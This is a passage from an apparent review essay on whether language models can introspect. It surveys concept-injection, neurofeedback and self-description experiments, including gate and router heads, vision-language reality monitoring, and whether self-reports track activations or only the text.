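Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Llama's average doesn't show that the model correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time when the labels were shuffled digits.

As a control, the researchers injected random directions of the same size. The models gave fewer correct answers than guessing would, so they weren't responding to just any large disturbance. In a second control, the researchers injected nothing and replaced the token with the concept word itself. Accuracy was also low, which partly answers the worry that models only notice odd input. But the averages are too high for concepts in general, because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best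 in earlier tests.

The researchers then copied the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an injection. Sets of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call *gate heads*, affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position it reports. Router heads attend to the token just after the altered one and bring information about the altered token's position to where the model answers.

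To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the answer "none" much more common, even when the router heads still carried the position. A model can therefore contain information about where a change occurred and still answer that nothing happened.

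These gate heads differ from the gate features found in Gemma-3-27B, which promote "no" until an injection suppresses them. The Gemma study found that no single attention layer mattered much for detection. This may be because the tasks differ. When the injection continues into the answer, the model can detect it as it answers, but to choose among ten earlier positions it needs attention to bring the information forward.

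### Training models to locate injections

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models directly on the ten-sentence task. For each example, they injected a vector into one sentence at a randomly chosen layer and trained the model to output that sentence's number. The accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over many layers and injection strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Larger models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion.

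The choice of training vectors made a large difference. The smallest model reached only 14.9% when trained on random noise instead of concept vectors. Always injecting at the same layer during training gave 28.2%. The model seems to have learned to detect concept-like changes across many layers, rather than every kind of disturbance.

The researchers also tested the models on comparing injection strengths, a task the models had not been trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in a version that also learned to name the concept. Guessing gives 50%, so this average was barely better than chance, though the researchers describe the result as generalization. The model's accuracy at the best combination of layer and strength rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is more convincing evidence of transfer.

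Training shows that a model's own output can contain this information, but not that the model could introspect before training. As with a linear probe, the training itself may create the link between the altered state and the answer.

### Content reported as seen or as thought

A vision-language model must also distinguish what is in the picture from what is only active inside the model. Psychologists call the human version of this *reality monitoring*. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave six models a picture and asked what they saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

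Only Gemma-3-27B clearly named injected concepts. When it was shown a plain grey picture and a concept was injected at the positions where it wrote its answer, it reported an injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the right concept without claiming to see it. It gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. The same injections produced the exact word in 31.3% of trials when the prompt asked about thoughts, but in only 3.3% when it asked for the first word that came to mind. An injection's tendency to make the model write a word therefore does not seem to explain most of Gemma's success, although the prompts may differ in other ways that matter.

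How Gemma described the concept changed with where it entered. These are the results for a grey picture, in per cent:

| Where the vector entered | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, layer 26 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| Image positions in the language model, layer 5 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Image positions in the language model, layer 21 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| The same positions and layer, random direction | 0.0 | 46.0 |
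| Answer positions in the language model, layer 37 | 22.7 | 44.7 |

The rows also differ in injection strength and in how the researchers made the vector, so position may not be the only cause. For the encoder and image positions, they made the concept vectors from pictures of the objects. Vectors made from words had no such effect at the image positions.

When the model reports seeing an injected object, it is not obviously failing at introspection. Adding what the encoder normally sends for a pizza gives the model much the same evidence as a pizza in the picture would. However, the model often reported an anomaly when the added vector was random and corresponded to no object.

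The results at the answer positions are harder to excuse, because the source Gemma reported changed with details that should not matter. Doubling the injection strength raised the share of trials in which Gemma claimed to see the concept from 22.7% to 51%. Putting an unrelated object in the picture cut correct thought reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. Asking about the injection before asking what was visible cut them to zero. With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures without any injection, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

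The confusion also affects ordinary descriptions. When the researchers injected visual vectors into the image positions for real photographs, 87% of one-sentence captions mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with none without an injection.

### Pointing, re-identification and unnamed detail

The philosophical debate about "that shade" suggested testing whether a model can point to a particular state and whether it can recognize that state again. The location experiments are a good test of pointing because a model can't choose the right one of ten positions by saying "yes" more often, repeating the injected word or knowing how neural networks work. Several small models pass the test with concepts that suit them. But they only have to find where something changed and can do so without registering what is there, just as someone can point to the noisy room in a building without knowing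 what is making the noise.

The models have not passed the re-identification test, because none of these experiments included it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closest by showing the model a list of nine concepts only after the injection had ended. But the model could still attend to the altered activations in its context, so it did not have to remember them. It also had to match the state to a name rather than to another occurrence of the same state. A real test would adapt Kelly's experiment with the two greens by injecting two similar vectors and clearing the context between them.

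Both tests matter most for details that have no name, but these experiments barely test such details. Researchers usually make a concept vector from a word or a familiar category, so the injected concept already has a name. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 150 concrete nouns, all easy to picture. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell dust from pizza in its own activations, which is much coarser than telling apart two similar shades of blue.

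These studies come closest to testing unnamed content when they inject random directions, which models usually report less well than concept vectors. Lindsey had to make random directions much stronger than ordinary concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and it still noticed only 9 in 100. But a random direction may correspond to nothing the model has learned, whereas a small difference in shade could lie in a direction the model uses all the time.

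The location experiments also suggest that models may have trouble with fine shades. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. The well-located concepts caused only slightly larger changes in what the gate heads read, but those changes were much better aligned with what the heads respond to. A linear probe might therefore easily distinguish two blues even if the difference between them lies in a direction to which these heads barely respond. Researchers could test this by showing a model ten identical patches, adding the difference between two neighbouring shades to the activations for one of them, and asking which patch had changed.

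## Reporting activations that arise naturally

Researchers who inject a concept already know what to check the model's report against, but when a state arises from ordinary input, they have to measure it first. *Don't Ask* found that asking models to rate their states changed those states, and it recommends trusting a self-report only if it tracks the state that existed before the question.

### Turning activations into labels

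Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, compared reports with measured activations by adapting *neurofeedback* from neuroscience. In a typical human experiment, a person looks at frightening pictures while a scanner records their brain activity. A computer converts the activity into a fear score and displays it, and the person tries to lower the score by whatever mental strategy works. The version for language models has five steps:

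1. The researchers took 1,200 sentences in which someone describes doing something morally acceptable or unacceptable. They used half to find directions in the model's activation space and kept the other half for the test.
2. For each test sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens and projected the average onto one of the directions.
3. They labelled the sentence 1 if the projection was above the median and 0 if it was below.
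4. They put many labelled sentences in a prompt and told the model that each label was a score for the "activation of your brain" during that sentence. They did not say which direction they had used.
5. They added a new sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher score to the token "1" or the token "0".

The prompt describes the scores before it presents any sentences, so the task may affect how the model processes the sentences. But each label comes after its sentence, and later tokens cannot change the activations of earlier ones, so the label does not affect the activations it describes.

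If h̄ is the average activation, w the direction and θ the median, the label is 1 when w · h̄ > θ. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and a sentence about helping a neighbour has the average (3, 2, 1). With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), its projection is

0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

A sentence about stealing a bicycle has the average (1, 5, 0.5) and a projection of 1.0. If the median is 2, the first sentence gets the label 1 and the second gets 0. The middle numbers, 2 and 5, differ most but have no effect because this direction gives them no weight. If a third sentence has the average (2, 0, 2), its projection is 2.8 and the model should answer "1".

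### Which directions models report best

One of the directions came from a linear probe for morality, so it had a clear meaning. The others were *principal components*. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers used several, ranging from the 1st to the 512th. Most of these overlapped little with the morality direction and had no obvious meaning.

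Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as the number of examples in the prompt grew. It learned the morality direction fastest and best. It was less accurate on the principal components, especially the late ones, which explain little of the variance. An ideal observer, the researchers' term for a linear classifier with direct access to the activations, did much better than the model on the same labels.

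Li, Xiong and colleagues infer that the directions a model can report span a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than the activation space, which has 4,096 in this model. They give no number for the reportable space, and their estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions is for the model's ability to change its activations on request. Prompts targeting components 1 to 32 moved the target more than they moved other components on average, but prompts targeting components 128 and 512 did not.

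If the inference is right, models should have trouble reporting fine perceptual detail, since the difference between two neighbouring blues probably explains little of the variance in a model's activations and has no name. But the experiment tests learning as well as access. A few hundred labelled sentences are consistent with many directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so a model might have perfect access to its activations and still fail to learn which direction determines the labels.

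Training can also improve a model's ability to report information that a probe could already read from its activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 32B at different stages of its training on a task like the location experiments, in which the model had to identify which of nine sentences had received a strong injection. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Llama's low accuracy on late components may therefore reflect what it had learned to do rather than a fixed limit on what it could report.

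### Labelling the text instead of the state

A model can also get the labels right by classifying the sentence's content. In the example above, it only has to learn that kind acts get 1 and thefts get 0. Singh and colleagues compare this to classifying a text as positive or negative. People wouldn't normally call that introspection, even though the decision depends on the model's activations, as every answer does.

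They tested this explanation in two ways. For the principal components, they trained linear probes on the vectors that represent the words before the model processes them in context. With similar numbers of examples, these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. For the morality direction, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe that defines the direction. Each sentence still has a projection on the new direction, but it no longer tracks the sentence's morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

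This drop could have occurred because the model had too few examples to pin down the direction, which also explains the poor results on late components. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with enough examples, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts very long prompts, and accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed low. This is evidence against a general ability to read any direction in activation space. It does not rule out access to particular directions that the model's later layers use, since a direction built from random labels may not be one of them. The probes on word vectors show that the model did not need to consult its state, but it may still have done so.

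The dispute is about *privileged access*, meaning information about one's own state that an outside observer lacks. For ordinary states, a model's access can be privileged only to a degree, because the input determines the activations and anyone with a copy of the model can recompute them. Siyuan Song and colleagues have proposed counting a self-report as introspective only if it is more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

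### Holding the text constant

To rule out the possibility that the model is only judging the text, researchers can keep the text the same and ask the model to change its internal state. Li, Xiong and colleagues tried this by telling the model to imitate one of the labels and then supplying the sentence. The activations still moved in the right direction, though much less than when the model wrote its own sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the labelled examples had shown the model what kind of sentence to write. The model might have planned a moral sentence, and its activations might have reflected that plan even while it processed the supplied one.

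Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. They told a model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without saying how they calculated it. If p is the probability that a probe assigns to a state such as positive sentiment, the score was 100p in some sessions and 100(1 − p) in others. A model that could control the state should end with a higher p under the first rule than under the second.

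The researchers compared the two rules in 120 settings, covering four models, three kinds of probe, five layers and two measures. The measures were the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence, for example as positive or negative. The rules differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 settings, including 24 of the 40 for sentiment but only 8 of the 40 that tested whether a statement was true. All the effects were small. Sentiment readings also drifted upwards under both rules, and even when the scores were random.

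Even the significant differences might come from the scores themselves, because the two rules give the model different numbers for the same state, and a run of high scores could make the activations more positive. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, avoided this by calculating the score the same way every time and telling the model to either raise or lower it. They also ran sessions with random scores so they could subtract the effect of the instruction alone.

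They used 42 measurements of the activations, only six of which were probes for named concepts. The rest included random directions among the middle and late principal components, directions that a separate network could not predict from the words, and measures of how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They scaled each score so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences.

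When models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when they processed sentences it wrote, so its success came from finding out which sentences scored well. With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over their scores. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scores differed by up to 2 points between the instructions to raise and to lower them.

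The effect in these three models is small, but the text cannot explain it. Because the effect is an average over all 42 measurements, it could come from slight movement in all of them or from a 14-point movement in the six named ones. It is also evidence of control rather than reporting. A person can learn to enlarge a circle on a screen that tracks their brain activity without being able to say what they are doing.

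### Reports about competing beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested reports more directly by changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. Their prompts set up a conflict, for example by citing an encyclopedia that names New York as the capital of France and then asking what the capital is. They treated the representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

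To measure a belief's strength, the researchers took activations from many layers and positions and inserted each into a separate prompt, replacing the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The strength of the belief in Paris was the share of these activations that led the model to mention Paris. They sorted the strengths into low, middle and high, gave the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to label new prompts. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 46% to 54%. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama was close to chance.

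The text can explain these scores too. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the word vectors for two names from each factual question, such as "France" and "New York". The probes received nothing else from the prompt, yet they scored 48% to 57%, which matched or exceeded the models' scores. They may have relied on how common the names are.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then injected an activation that represented the false answer. On factual questions, Gemma reported a high strength for the false answer 47% of the time, up from 17%, and for the true answer 23% of the time, down from 35%. The reports therefore depend on the internal state, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires, and both changed in the right direction. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could estimate the strengths from its representations of the two names, and the injection would then disturb that estimate.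 Adding a representation of New York may have much the same effect as mentioning New York more forcefully. The experiment is good evidence that an internal change can alter the report, but weaker evidence that the report is about the internal state.

### Training models to describe their own features

Training a model might produce better reports than giving it examples in a prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and another language model had already written a short description of each. The researchers inserted a feature's direction into the input of the model being trained, as if it were a word, and trained the model to produce the description.

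They then tested the models on 1,550 new features, using a language model to judge how closely each answer matched the existing description. They also asked for descriptions of whole activations. To score these, another model used the description to predict how strongly each word in a text would match the activation, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the true values. These are some of the results, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

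| Model giving the description | New features | Whole activations | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1 |

Without training, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40.1 on features, even when counting the best of five attempts. Training helped it much more than it helped Qwen3-8B, especially with few examples. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features and Qwen reached 35%.

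Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own features. But the two closest relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as it did. An instruction-trained relative of Gemma-2-9B described Gemma's features better than Gemma's own copy did, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. The advantage therefore comes more from having similar activations than from being the same model.

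Singh and colleagues call the advantage a consequence of architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, whereas a different model has to learn to translate them. The results for the 70B model fit this explanation well. Its activations are longer than the target's, so the researchers added a matrix to convert them. When they first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations, the model scored 74.1 on new features, compared with 63.9 when the matrix started from random values. "Architecture" is a little too broad, though, because two networks with the same design can still learn to arrange their activations differently.

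The explanation does not cover all of Li, Guo and colleagues' results. In another task, the models had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B". They received only text, so they had no activations to translate. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got 83.4% of the predictions completely right, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer with and without the hint. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation can count as privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

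Other studies have given mixed results on whether models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Both studies concern behaviour, so neither shows that a model can describe one of its internal features.

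### Features without names

None of these studies shows a model referring to an unnamed feature of its own activations. The work with principal components comes closest, because the label "1" can name a direction that had no name, much as invented names did for squiggles. But probes on the word vectors alone did as well as the models, so the label may have referred to something in the text rather than to the model's activations. Baldelli and colleagues used many unnamed directions, but only asked models to shift their activations along them.

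Li, Guo and colleagues trained their models on features that already had descriptions, so a model could not score well on a feature that no phrase fits. The existing descriptions were also often poor. Of 100 answers that the judge gave the lowest score, the researchers blamed about 44 on vague or wrong descriptions and about 27 on clear mistakes by the trained model. A model could lose points for describing a feature more precisely than the existing description did.

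Researchers could test whether a model can refer to a feature it has no name for by combining neurofeedback with an intervention. They would choose a direction in the model's activations that separates similar blues that the model calls by the same name, label many patches 0 or 1 by their projection onto that direction, and show the model these examples. If it labelled new patches correctly, it would have learned a name for the difference, but that name might describe the patches rather than its activations. The researchers would then shift the activations for a patch across the boundary without changing the picture. If the label changed, that would show that the model's answer depended on its activations. The model might still treat the change as a real difference in colour, as Gemma did when it reported seeing injected objects, so it would also have to distinguish the altered patch from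 one that really is a different blue.
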